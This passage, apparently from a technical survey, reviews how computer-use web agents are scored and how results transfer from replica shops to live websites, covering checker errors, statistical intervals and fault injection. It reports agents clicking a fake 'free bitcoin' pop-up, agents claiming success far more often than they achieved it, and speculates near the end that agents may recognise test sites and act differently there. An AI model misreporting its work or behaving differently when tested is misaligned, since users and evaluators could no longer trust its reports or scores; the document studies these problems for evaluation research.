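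Tang and colleagues reduced this risk by giving participants an invented name, address and password. Kodandaram and colleagues couldn't do the same because they wanted to study people's everyday work on their own computers. They treated the logs as potentially sensitive, collected no more than they needed, replaced names with identifiers, and restricted access to the research team. Participants could skip any task or leave the study.

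Some participants protected themselves by not using the agent for banking, passwords or personal documents, so GPT-5's success rate of 52.5% applies only to tasks that people were willing to give it.

On a controlled website, researchers can avoid collecting much of participants' private data by recording only the test pages and leaving password fields out of the keystroke log. This is safer than deleting the data later. In supervised tests, the agent may also send screenshots to the company that hosts its model, which participants need to know before they agree to take part.

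## Scoring runs and comparing agents

Even with a complete log, a person or program has to decide whether the run succeeded. This checker can mark a run as a failure when it did what the user asked (a false negative) or as a success when it didn't (a false positive).

### Where each kind of checker goes wrong

The simplest checker compares the agent's final reply with a reference answer. Suppose the task is to find the price of the cheapest kettle, and the reference is "£16". A checker that requires exactly this text rejects "16 pounds". One that only requires the reply to contain "£16" accepts a list of all nineteen prices, and also "the cheapest kettle is not £16".

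WebArena's answer checks have rejected correct answers and accepted ones that should have failed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts about books, and WebArena scored it as a failure. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent could pass some tasks by listing everything on the site, because the checker ignored whatever surrounded the right answer. The paper applies its Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which sets out tests for problems like these, to ten benchmarks and finds flaws in how seven of them decided whether a task had succeeded.

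A checker can also look at the page's address, or at an element such as the heading of an order confirmation. This works as long as the site hasn't changed since the check was written. Some of OSWorld's Chrome tasks use live websites, and Zhu and colleagues found that changes to those sites had broken 13 of 46 tasks, which lowered one leading agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. A replica site changes only when researchers change it, but they do so every time they make a treatment version. If a check finds the newsletter box by its position in the page code, adding a pop-up may make the check read the wrong element. A page check may also examine too little. In an example from *OSWorld 2.0*, a task asks for the shortest walking route, and a checker that compared only the waypoints would accept a driving route.

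A checker that reads the database doesn't depend on page layout, because the kettle order is the same record whichever buttons the agent clicked. However, whoever writes the checker still has to anticipate every acceptable final state. OSWorld's checkers, which inspect the computer's final state, rejected valid alternative solutions in eight of the 57 recorded failures that Dong and colleagues examined.

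A state check can also reward an agent for doing nothing. In the airline part of τ-Bench, 38% of the tasks are impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes them by leaving the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that returns an empty reply passes all of these tasks. It scores 38% overall, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o, which scores 35%.

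A rule that is right for one starting state may be wrong for another. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) had language models write checkers as short programs, then changed the starting data without changing the task's wording. One task required the agent to reassign an item and keep its status, which was originally "Active". One program always required "Active", so when the item started as "Dormant", it rejected the correct result and accepted a wrong change to "Active". Of 172 programs that made no errors on the original data, nine made at least one after a relevant change. The kettle checker has the same flaw if it requires the newsletter field to be "no" for a customer who had already subscribed.

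Model judges can handle different wordings, but they make errors that a simpler check would avoid. One WebArena task asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, and the reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, a total of 53 minutes. The model judge accepted this reply, but a search for "63" would have rejected it. The judge also accepted empty replies on tasks whose reference answer was "N/A". Zhu and colleagues estimate that the flaws in WebArena's string matching and model judge together inflated performance by 1.4% to 5.2%.

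*OSWorld 2.0* limits this risk by giving its model judges checklists of yes-or-no questions. Its developers first tested each judge on correct results and on wrong results that looked similar. Model judges account for 11.53% of the total score, and never more than half of the score for a single task.

Human reviewers also disagree, so their judgments aren't a perfect standard for measuring the other checkers. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, two groups of reviewers independently judged the same 104 recorded runs using the same written rules. They agreed on about 89, so at least one group must have been wrong about each of the other 15. These runs were harder than average because the researchers had included every run on which two model judges disagreed. Reviewers would agree more often on a benchmark with easier cases.

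Researchers can find many of these errors before testing a real agent. They can run one agent that does nothing and another that lists every possible answer, and check that both fail. They can also have a person complete the task correctly by an unusual route, and check that this run passes.

### Repairing WebArena's checkers

*WebArena Verified* keeps WebArena's sites and repairs the scoring. As well as clarifying ambiguous instructions, its developers made three main changes:

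- **Comparing values.** The original checkers searched for a piece of text. The new ones take account of the type of answer and convert different formats to a common one, so a price can match however the agent writes it.
- **Checking the back end.** When a task changes something on the site, the checker verifies the stored state.
- **A fixed reply format.** The agent returns its answer as structured data with an explicit status code. A checker can then distinguish "no such product exists" from an empty reply.

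In the kettle test, such a reply could be `{"status": "success", "price": 16}`. This makes scoring more predictable, but an agent that finds the right price may still fail if it replies in ordinary prose.

The repairs reduced false negatives by about 11% for one baseline agent. This could mean 11 in every 100 wrongly failed runs now pass, or that the false-negative rate fell by 11 percentage points, which would usually be a much larger improvement. A figure from one agent also doesn't show how much another agent's score would change.

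*WebArena Verified* offers a subset of 137 difficult tasks that costs 83% less to run than the full set of 812. Scores on the two sets aren't comparable, because the subset leaves out the easier tasks.

### Two audits of recorded failures

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues audited 150 runs that had been recorded as failures on five benchmarks. Two model judges, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, reviewed each run's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of human reviewers then checked all 74 runs on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, plus 30 on which they agreed. For these runs, the final label was the verdict both groups reached, or a majority vote if they disagreed. The other 46 runs kept the label both models had given, so the audit would have missed any mistake the models shared.

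| Benchmark | Failures examined | Correct result rejected | Broken task | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

Overall, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. In 10.7% of the runs judged failures, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected the result. In another 4.7%, the task was impossible as set. All five wrong verdicts on AssistantBench involved impossible tasks. Its questions require searching the open web, where agents ran into CAPTCHAs and search engines that didn't work.

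The differences between benchmarks are uncertain because the samples are small. The 95% interval for the share of wrong verdicts is about 10% to 42% for WebArena and 0% to about 14% for WorkArena, where none of the 24 verdicts was wrong. WorkArena checks records in ServiceNow, which may be more reliable than matching answers. But OSWorld also checks stored state, and its checkers still rejected eight correct results.

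Without screenshots, one model judge changed its verdict on 12 runs and the other on 13. The first found 8 false negatives instead of 14, and the second found 6 instead of 10. Scoring mistakes are therefore harder to find when a benchmark publishes only text logs.

The audit found that checkers had missed some correct work. But it examined no recorded successes, so it can't show how many of those were false or whether the benchmarks' scores are too low overall.

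*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, October 2026) reported a similar review for a 165-task subset of WebArena. The researchers ran GPT 5.5 with a structured memory in four settings, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps and with or without a written guide to procedures on the site. People then reviewed every run that the original checker had marked as failed.

| Setting | Original score | Score after review | Failures overturned |
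|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 29.7% | 35.2% | 9 of 116 |
| 15 steps, with guide | 29.7% | 37.0% | 12 of 116 |
| 25 steps | 26.1% | 34.5% | 14 of 122 |
| 25 steps, with guide | 30.9% | 38.2% | 12 of 114 |

The review raised scores by between 5.45 and 8.49 percentage points. With 15 steps, the original checker gave the versions with and without the guide the same score, but after the review the version with the guide had three more successes.

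The reviewers didn't accept the agent's claim that it had finished. In one run, the agent entered the right dates for a sales report but never ran it, and the reviewers still counted the run as a failure. In the best setting, the agent's memory recorded 100% completion in seven of the 102 runs that still counted as failures. Like the July audit, this one corrected only runs scored as failures, so the new scores could still include false successes.

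Both audits also looked at why agents failed, which a success rate doesn't show. In 36 of the 122 genuine failures in the July audit, the agent kept repeating an action that changed nothing. One clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed no results. Gan and colleagues attributed 32 of their 102 failures to scrolling up and down without finding anything new. These shares are rough, because the two model judges in the July audit agreed only moderately on the causes. They are still useful, because a developer would fix endless scrolling differently from inaccurate clicking.

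### Correcting a score

If `s` is the recorded success rate and `f` is the share of recorded failures that were really successes, the corrected score is

`s + (1 − s)f`

provided that every recorded success is genuine. Suppose an agent has a recorded score of 60%, and 10.7% of its failures are false negatives, as in the July audit. The corrected score is

`0.60 + 0.40 × 0.107 ≈ 0.643`

or 64.3%. The right value for `f` is 10.7%, because the 15.3% also includes broken tasks that the agent didn't complete. The 95% interval for `f` runs from 6.7% to 16.6%, which gives corrected scores from 62.7% to 66.6%.

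False successes would lower the result. If a share `g` of the recorded successes is false, the formula becomes

`s(1 − g) + (1 − s)f`

With `g` at about 7%, the two kinds of error cancel and the score returns to 60%. If `g` were also 10.7%, the corrected score would be 57.9%. Auditing only the failures therefore can't show whether this agent's score is too low or too high. Zhu and colleagues give a correction that assumes equal error rates in both directions, and it lowers the best score on BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, from 74.9% to about 69%.

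Researchers also can't simply apply the 10.7% rate to another agent, even on the same tasks with the same checker. Suppose a checker rejects one in ten correct results and makes no other errors. If a weak agent completes 20 of 100 tasks, the checker rejects two of those, so 2 of the agent's 82 recorded failures (2.4%) are false. If a strong agent completes 90 tasks, the checker rejects nine, so 9 of its 19 recorded failures (47%) are false. The checker rejects the same share of correct results for both agents, but false failures make up more of the strong agent's total because it has far fewer genuine ones.

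A checker may also reject correct results more often for some agents than for others. For example, one agent may reply with a bare number while another writes a full sentence that the checker can't match. In the WebArena-Lite audit, about 10% of the recorded failures were actually successes, roughly half the rate for WebArena in the July audit. The difference could come from the small July sample or from the choice of agents and tasks. A correction to an agent's score is most trustworthy when it is based on a random sample of that agent's runs, including those recorded as successes.

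### Full completion and partial credit

*OSWorld 2.0* reports two scores from the same runs. The full-completion score is the share of tasks that the agent finished. The partial score is the average share of credit that it earned from each task's checkpoints. The partial score distinguishes an agent that misses only the last step of a two-hour task from one that never starts, since both get zero for that task under full completion.

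The best configuration of Claude Opus 4.8 had a full-completion score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. The partial scores are about 18 percentage points apart, whereas comparing GPT-6 Astra's partial score with Claude's full-completion score would misleadingly give a gap of 52 points. Even the comparison of partial scores is valid only if both models were tested on the same release of the tasks, with the same step limit and similar harnesses.

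The choice of score can also reverse a ranking. When agents could send several tool calls per step, Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 18.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, but GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on partial credit, 49.5% to 48.9%.

An agent can have a high average partial score but complete few tasks, because missing one requirement prevents full completion. If each task had 27 checkpoints and an agent passed each independently with a probability of 97%, its average partial score would be 97%, but it would complete only 44% of the tasks. Real checkpoints aren't independent, since an agent that opens the wrong file may fail several at once.

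Someone also has to decide how much each checkpoint is worth. Suppose the kettle task gives equal credit for placing an order, choosing the right product, buying exactly one and leaving the newsletter field at "no". An agent that orders correctly but subscribes the customer gets 75%, although avoiding emails was half of what the customer asked for. An agent that never opens the shop gets 25%, because the field was already "no" at the start. Partial scores help show where agents get stuck, but the full-completion rate is more useful to a customer who wants the whole task done.

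### How certain a success rate is

Because an agent may act differently in each run, researchers need to report how uncertain its success rate is. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend the Wilson interval for the success rate on one fixed task:

`centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)`

`half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)`

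`n` is the number of runs, `p` is the observed success rate, and `z` is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Suppose an agent succeeds in 11 of 16 runs of the kettle task, so `p` is 0.6875. Then

`centre = (0.6875 + 0.1201) / 1.2401 ≈ 0.651`

`half-width = (1.96 / 1.2401) × √(0.0134 + 0.0038) ≈ 0.207`

The interval is about 44% to 86%, so sixteen runs are too few to distinguish an agent that succeeds 50% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time.

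The more familiar Wald interval, `p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n)`, gives a similar range here, 46% to 91%. It is weakest when every run has the same result. After 16 successes in 16 runs, the Wald interval has zero width, which implies that the agent will never fail, while the Wilson interval is 81% to 100%.

This happens often because agents tend to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. D'Oro and colleagues simulated tests with success rates based on real agents' results in phone apps. With three runs each, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 25% of the time. The Wilson interval contained it close to the intended 95% of the time, even with a single run.

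Neither interval allows for errors by the checker, and more runs don't remove them.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, researchers can compare their results task by task. Only the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails help to distinguish the agents.

In the WebArena-Lite audit, with a 25-step limit, GPT 5.5's reviewed score was 63 successes with the guide and 57 without it. The agent passed 20 tasks only with the guide and 14 only without it. If the guide had no effect, each of these 34 tasks would be equally likely to be in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 39% of the time (`p = .392`). The result is therefore weak evidence that the guide helped.

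Pairing the runs lowers the standard error of the 3.6-percentage-point improvement from about 5.3 points to 3.5. The 95% interval still runs from about −3 to 11 points, which is too wide to rule out no improvement.

Each task had only one run in each setting, so nobody can tell which of the 34 changes the guide caused. With a 15-step limit, two of the 22 tasks that had no guide (9%) changed outcome between the settings, compared with 11 of the 143 tasks that had one (8%). Twenty-two tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, but outcomes clearly can change without a guide. Gan and colleagues describe the changed outcomes as informative about where the guide alters behaviour. Running each setting twice would have shown how many changes to expect by chance.

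### Many runs of few tasks

Repeated runs of one task tend to succeed or fail together, as do instances of one task template. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks 100 times each, always passing five and always failing the other five. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent gives a success rate of 50% with an interval from 47% to 53%. But the runs cover only ten tasks. Treating each task as one observation gives an interval from 24% to 76%, which is a much better guide to how the agent might do on ten new tasks of the same kind.

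The narrow interval is still correct as an estimate of how often the agent succeeds on these ten tasks. Researchers therefore need to say whether they are measuring performance on a fixed set of tasks or using that set to estimate performance on similar ones.

The same issue arises at several levels when a test has different sites, several tasks on each site, several starting states for each task, and repeated runs. For tests like this, D'Oro and colleagues use a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the results:

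1. Within each app, draw as many tasks as there were originally, allowing the same task to come up more than once.
2. For each of these tasks, draw from its starting states in the same way.
3. For each starting state, draw from its runs.
4. Calculate each app's success rate and average the rates over the apps.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

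In the main simulation, intervals made by redrawing only the runs contained the true average 17% of the time. Redrawing the starting states as well raised this to 56%, and also redrawing the tasks raised it to 95%. These figures depend on how much the simulated tasks differ from one another. In another simulation, with three runs per starting state, redrawing only the runs produced intervals that contained the true average 60% of the time. Redrawing runs, starting states and tasks produced intervals that always contained it, so they were wider than necessary.

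The method does not resample the apps, so its interval applies only to the apps in the test. Similarly, the interval for a website test would apply to new tasks on the same replica shop, but not to a different shop.

### A high score without looking at the screen

A perfect reset makes tests repeatable, but it also lets a fixed list of clicks pass them. D'Oro and colleagues recorded a strong model's successful runs and wrote a script of about one megabyte that repeated the same actions without observing the screen.

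| Benchmark | Original model | Success rate of the model | Success rate of the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 of 201 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

OSWorld and MobileWorld, a benchmark of phone apps, start each task from the same state every time. The script can beat the model because its makers kept a successful run for each task whenever they had one, while the model has to find a solution again in every attempt. If the model succeeds on a task with probability `p` and the makers record `k` attempts, the chance that they have a successful run to copy is

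`1 − (1 − p)^k`

If `p` is 30%, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83%. On a site that always behaves the same way, the script then succeeds every time. Researchers average the chance of at least one success over all tasks and report it as `pass@k`, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in `k` attempts.

`pass@k` counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. This makes sense for writing code, where a programmer can discard four bad versions and keep the fifth, but it is misleading for shopping tasks, where each failed attempt may have lasting effects. An agent that orders the wrong kettle twice and the right one on the third attempt succeeds under `pass@3`, even though the customer has also bought two wrong kettles. The single-attempt success rate is closer to what the customer cares about.

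D'Oro and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks largely measure whether an agent knows the right sequence of actions. Their experiment shows that a high score doesn't require reading the screen, but it doesn't show that Opus 4.6 got its score from memory. A capable model had to find the solutions before the script could use them.

On DigiWorld, the team's own benchmark of 15 Android apps, the script almost always failed because the app's data, colours and opening screen could change between runs, as could details of the task, such as the amount of a payment. The model was also sensitive to these changes. When only the visual theme differed, its success rate on otherwise identical tasks changed by an average of 16 percentage points. Some of that is chance, because two small sets of runs rarely give exactly the same rate even when nothing has changed.

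Researchers who vary a replica website in this way have to make sure that each new version of the task still works. DigiWorld's software checks that the data make the task possible, for example that an account holds enough money for a transfer. It also runs the checker before any agent has acted and discards every version that already passes.

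## Whether results hold on live websites

A fixed list of clicks can pass a controlled test because the site starts in the same state every time and always responds the same way. Live sites change, fail to load, block some visitors and show different pages to different people. A result from a replica shop may therefore support some claims about live shops but not others.

### Four claims and the evidence each needs

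The hardest claim to support is that an agent succeeds about as often on live websites as on a replica. For example, an agent that buys the right kettle in 80% of runs on a replica shop would also have to do so in about 80% of runs on live shops. Any cookie banner or slow page missing from the replica can change the success rate. Supporting the claim requires running the same agent, with the same harness, tasks and checker, on the replica and on enough live shops to represent the ones people use.

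Agents can keep the same ranking on live websites even if all their success rates fall, as long as they fall by similar amounts. But if one agent reads accessibility trees and another reads screenshots, unlabelled buttons on live shopping sites would lower only the first agent's success rate and could reverse the order. To check a ranking, researchers need to run several agents on both controlled and live sites and find differences between the agents that are too large to be chance.

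The direction of a treatment effect is often easier to carry over. In the first section's example, 62% of runs ended with a subscription when the newsletter box was ticked in advance, and 4% when it wasn't. If half of the runs on a live shop fail before the checkout, these rates might become 31% and 2%. The effect shrinks from 58 to 29 percentage points but keeps its direction. Confirming this takes a treatment and a control version of the live page, with chance deciding which one each run gets. The shop's owner can arrange that, or researchers can change the page in the browser, as SusBench does. (SimGym's 77% is about something else, whether agents predict how people respond to a new design.)

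Finally, researchers may want to know how often a behaviour occurs in real use. This frequency is

`F = Σ_k q_k × P(b | k)`

How often a behaviour occurs on live websites is its rate on each kind of page, weighted by the share of users' tasks that involve that kind of page. If 62% of purchases end with a subscription when the checkout ticks the box in advance, 4% do when it doesn't, and 5% of live checkouts tick it, then about 7% of all purchases end with a subscription (`0.05 × 0.62 + 0.95 × 0.04 ≈ 0.07`). If 40% of live checkouts tick it, the figure is 27%. A replica can measure the rate for each kind of checkout, but only a survey of live shops and logs of real requests can show how common each kind is in users' tasks.

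The absolute rate needs predictive validity, the standard term for a score's ability to predict performance in deployment (Caban, 2026, *Measurement Without Validity*).

### Three shops and their copies

One way to test the absolute rate is to copy a live site and run the same tasks on the original and the copy. Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ShopGym*, did this with three online shops. Their system builds a shop as follows:

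1. A program downloads the original's public material, including its home page, product catalogue and policy pages.
2. A planning agent divides up the exploration. Other agents then browse the shop and describe its layout, menus, filters and price range, leaving out brand and product names.
3. Coding agents build a new shop from this description, one feature at a time.
4. After each round of coding, programs check that the pages load, and another agent opens the shop in a browser and reports faults. A fresh coding agent then works on the faults.

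The system can fill a shop with invented products, but it used real product data for the three copies in the paired test. An extra agent matched the look of the original. Names and contact details were still invented.

GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash each did about as well on the copies as on the real shops. In a closer comparison, GPT-5 attempted every task three times on each version. It succeeded in 72.7% of runs on the real shops and 72.4% on the copies, averaging 13.1 and 13.3 steps respectively.

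| Task | Real shops | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Find a named product | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Find a similar product | 88.9% | 93.3% |
| Browse a collection | 80.0% | 77.8% |
| Use a filter | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Long shopping task | 60.4% | 55.6% |
| Look up the returns policy | 44.4% | 66.7% |
| Look up the shipping policy | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| All tasks | 72.7% | 72.4% |

GPT-5's totals on the copies and the real shops are nearly identical because differences between task types cancel out. GPT-5 did better on the copies at filtering and finding policies, but worse at long tasks. Savadikar and colleagues attribute the better results to cleaner page code and shorter policy pages. A task set with more filtering would have made the copies look easier than the real shops. The gaps for the two policy tasks may mean little, since their percentages are consistent with only nine runs on each version.

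The published percentages imply about 330 runs on the real shops and 348 on the copies. If these runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two would be about plus or minus 7 percentage points. The runs come from only three shops, so the difference for a fourth shop is more uncertain than that. Most of the team works at Shopify, and the tasks assume some of a shop platform's standard page addresses, so the three shops may resemble each other more than shops in general do. Generating a shop costs about $60, so cost wouldn't prevent a test with thirty shops.

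GPT-5 also failed in similar ways on both versions. The researchers sorted the failures into six types, such as choosing the wrong filter or never adding the product to the basket, and the shares of these types had a correlation of 0.960 across the two versions. Most of that correlation comes from one type, runs that missed a page address the task required, which made up about 40% of failures on each version. Without it, the correlation among the other five types is about 0.64. The same address rule applied to both versions, so some of the agreement may come from the scoring rather than the agent.

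In 26.8% of matched runs, GPT-5 succeeded on one version of the site and failed on the other. Savadikar and colleagues conclude that the copies exercise the same skills but aren't exact replicas. But chance could produce much of this disagreement. If every run had a 72.5% chance of success, about 40% of pairs would differ even on the same site (`2 × 0.725 × 0.275`). Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the expected share is lower, but interpreting the 26.8% requires knowing how often two runs on the same real shop differ. The three attempts per task would make it possible to calculate that rate.

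GPT-5 also judged the runs, including its own. If it is equally lenient with both versions, the comparison still holds, but the 72% could be too high. A person checking a sample of runs from each version could determine whether GPT-5 judged them equally and whether the 72% is accurate.

The test is weak evidence about rankings because it covers only three models, which would come out in the same order on both versions by chance one time in six. The tasks also end when the right products are in the basket and include no login, payment or sponsored products, so the agreement is not evidence that results would also match for something like a newsletter box at the checkout.

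### Adding faults and noise

Copies of shopping sites leave out delays, changes in stock and the experiments that shops run on their visitors. Researchers can restore these conditions one at a time and measure how much each one lowers agents' performance. WebForge builds pop-ups and delays into its sites, while three other projects compare the same tasks with and without disturbances.

*WAREX* uses a proxy to delay or replace pages before they reach the agent. To simulate a network error, the proxy waits ten seconds and then returns an error page. To simulate a server error, it returns the code that sites send when something fails on their side. All the agents in the main experiment used GPT-4o. In some runs, they had an extra instruction to refresh the page after a temporary error.

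| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | With instruction | Server error | With instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |

On WebArena, agents took an average of 12.6 steps without faults and about three with either fault, so they mostly gave up early. On WebVoyager, network errors cut success from 42% to 2%, and adding a short instruction brought it back to 41%. The 2% therefore reflects a gap in the agent's instructions more than its ability to use websites. For server errors on WebVoyager, the paper's text reports a gain of only 0.25%, which doesn't match its table. The instruction helped less on WebArena and hardly at all on REAL.

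These rates also apply only to tasks in which a fault occurs. If one WebVoyager task in a hundred hit a network error, the overall success rate would fall from 42% to 41.6%. The effect of faults on live sites depends on how common they are, which the experiment doesn't measure.

WAREX also tested an attack on REAL's 112 tasks, using a pop-up that offered free bitcoin and had a large green "accept" button. GPT-4o clicked the button in 97.3% of tasks and Qwen2.5-VL in 86.6%, the lowest rate among the three models tested. After clicking, some agents continued the task on the site that opened, and one searched for a laptop on a prank website. The preferred response was to declare the task impossible immediately, but an agent told to finish its task has little reason to do that. Agents usually handled ordinary pop-ups that had a close button.

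These are older models, and training may fix some of the problem. The 2026 version of *WAREX* reports that training a small open model on examples of recovery from faults raised its error recovery rate by a relative 88.9%.

Newer models still perform worse when pages are untidy. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 42 kinds of disturbance, including blurred pages, fake search bars and tiny close buttons. Their 207 tasks cover saved web pages and phone apps. They tested five web agents, four built on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.8, and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

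The disturbances lowered the scores of all five web agents, by 13.8% to 42.9% of the original score. The strongest agent, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. The WebVoyager agent fell from 31.3% to 17.9%, the largest relative drop. But Self-Operating Computer lost slightly more in percentage points (14.2 against 13.4), so which of the two looks more robust depends on the measure.

Counting the best of three attempts may hide part of the damage, but a limit of ten steps could exaggerate it, since closing a pop-up uses a step. People could finish the tasks within the limit, but agents often take longer routes.

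Safety scores also fell. The Claude agent avoided unsafe actions in 98.6% of runs without disturbances and 78.6% of runs with them. Testing on a replica without disturbances could therefore make harmful behaviour look rarer than it would be on pages that have them.

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 149 tasks across ten generated websites and measured the share of checkpoints passed rather than the share of tasks completed.

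| Disturbance | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | about 54% |
| Hidden and decoy elements in the page code | 49.8% |
| Some actions fail at random | 46.1% |
| Elements moved, rotated or resized | 45.8% |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page explains this | 31.3% |
| Some buttons need a double click, with no explanation | 26.2% |

The largest drops come from requiring a double click, which is the least realistic change because few websites require one. The random failures are also severe, with each action having a 35% chance of failing. These results are useful for finding weaknesses, but their average wouldn't predict success on live sites. People passed every checkpoint in all seven conditions, so the tasks remained possible.

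Disturbances also made agents more likely to report success when they had failed. In the worst condition, a model claimed 5.3 times as many successes as it achieved. The checker on a replica site catches these false reports, but a customer on a live site may have only the agent's own report to rely on.

The ranking of models in StressWeb changed little when pop-ups appeared. The top three models kept their order, GPT-5.2 dropped from fourth to sixth, and the rank correlation with the undisturbed test was about 0.90. In RealGUINoise, however, two phone agents both solved 40.0% of tasks without disturbances, but 25.7% and 8.6% with them. Those rates are nine and three tasks out of 35, so the exact gap is uncertain, but equal scores without disturbances are weak evidence that two agents will do equally well elsewhere.

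### What tests on live sites have found

Tests on live websites include these conditions as often as they occur. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Human evaluators found much lower success rates than the agents' developers had reported on WebVoyager. Many recent agents did no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, although OpenAI's Operator and Claude's computer-use agent did.

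WebVoyager also uses live sites, so this drop must come from something other than the move from controlled sites to live ones, such as differences in the tasks, the websites and the judging. WebVoyager had known problems with all three.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later ran 12 models on Online-Mind2Web in two harnesses. GPT-5 in the old SeeAct harness scored highest, at 42.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4 in the Browser-Use harness reached 40.0%. The difference is about seven of the 300 tasks, too few to say which combination is better. Running the full set cost $171 with the first combination and $1,577 with the second. These models date from 2025, and current ones may score much higher.

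GPT-5 succeeded on 42.3% of tasks in one live test and in 72.7% of runs in another, on the real shops in ShopGym. The 30-point gap between these live tests is far larger than the 0.3-point gap between the real shops and their copies. Comparing a controlled benchmark's score with a live benchmark's score can't show how much the change of setting matters, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways. Measuring that effect requires a paired test like ShopGym's, with more shops and more kinds of tasks.

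### Drift, CAPTCHAs and personalisation

Because live websites change over time, researchers who compare two agents should run both on each task within minutes of each other. This keeps site changes from skewing the ranking, but the success rates still apply only to the sites as they were that day. Rerunning the same older agent each month would show whether the tasks have become easier or harder.

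Even agents run at the same moment may get different pages. Savadikar and colleagues point out that shops running experiments on their visitors can serve different versions to different requests, so one agent may get the old checkout and another the new one. These differences tend to average out over many runs, but with a single run per task they remain in the comparison.

Researchers who test agents on live websites must decide whether a run blocked by a CAPTCHA counts as a failure. Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of runs without a CAPTCHA and fails every run with one. If one run in ten has a CAPTCHA, its overall success rate is 63%. Excluding those runs raises the rate to 70%, and letting a person solve the CAPTCHA, as the revised WebVoyager rules allow, might do the same. The 63% rate measures what a user gets from the agent working alone, while the 70% rate is a better measure of how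 well it handles the task itself. Readers can calculate both if a study reports how many runs met a CAPTCHA.

Personalisation is harder to reproduce. A shop may recommend products based on past orders, so a customer with ten years of purchases can see a different page from the one shown to a fresh browser profile. WebArena gives its account a history, but its shop serves every agent the same pages. On a live shop, researchers could create several accounts with different histories and assign them to runs at random, though the results would cover only the histories they chose.

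### Sites that identify agents

A live site can also treat an agent differently because it is an agent. *Whose Agent Are You?* tested whether a site can detect agents. Six agents, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each visited a website 30 times. The site recorded request timing, the technical details a browser sends when it connects, and every click, key press and mouse movement. A simple classifier used these records to distinguish the six agents from each other, from people and from traditional web crawlers with 100% accuracy.

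Some signs that a visitor is an agent are easy to detect. In 89% of its requests, Browser Use sent a combination of headers that no ordinary browser would produce. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT left out the header that states the user's preferred language. Skyvern and AutoGen filled in text boxes with almost no key presses, because their harnesses insert the text directly.

The 100% figure may not hold elsewhere. All the visits followed the same instructions on a single site. The researchers also think one of the strongest signs, the order in which a browser lists its encryption methods, probably depends on the machine running the agent. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise some of the machines, and an agent on a customer's own laptop could look quite different.

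Still, a shop can probably identify common agents much of the time if it wants to. According to earlier work the paper cites, some sites give detected bots CAPTCHAs or misleading content, though only 2% of the 10,000 most popular sites actively block them. A shop could also show agents different prices or a different checkout, but the experiment doesn't show that any shop does this.

A replica that serves every visitor the same pages can't show whether a live website treats agents differently from people. Researchers could test this by having a person and an agent visit the same live page at the same time, with equivalent accounts, and comparing what each receives. They would need to repeat the test with pairs of people, because two people may also get different pages.

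### Agents that identify test sites

An agent might also recognise a test site and act differently there. Clues could include a web address that points to the local machine, a shop called Omnizon, invented brands or a payment card with an obviously fake number.

An agent that recognises a test could behave better or worse than it would on a live website. If it was trained to behave well in tests, it might inspect the newsletter box more carefully on a replica than on a live shop, so the replica would make it look safer than it is. Or it might conclude that the money isn't real and accept an expensive add-on that it would otherwise refuse. This matters most for tests of tendencies, because an agent that recognises a test has less reason to change what it does when the task is simply to find a product.

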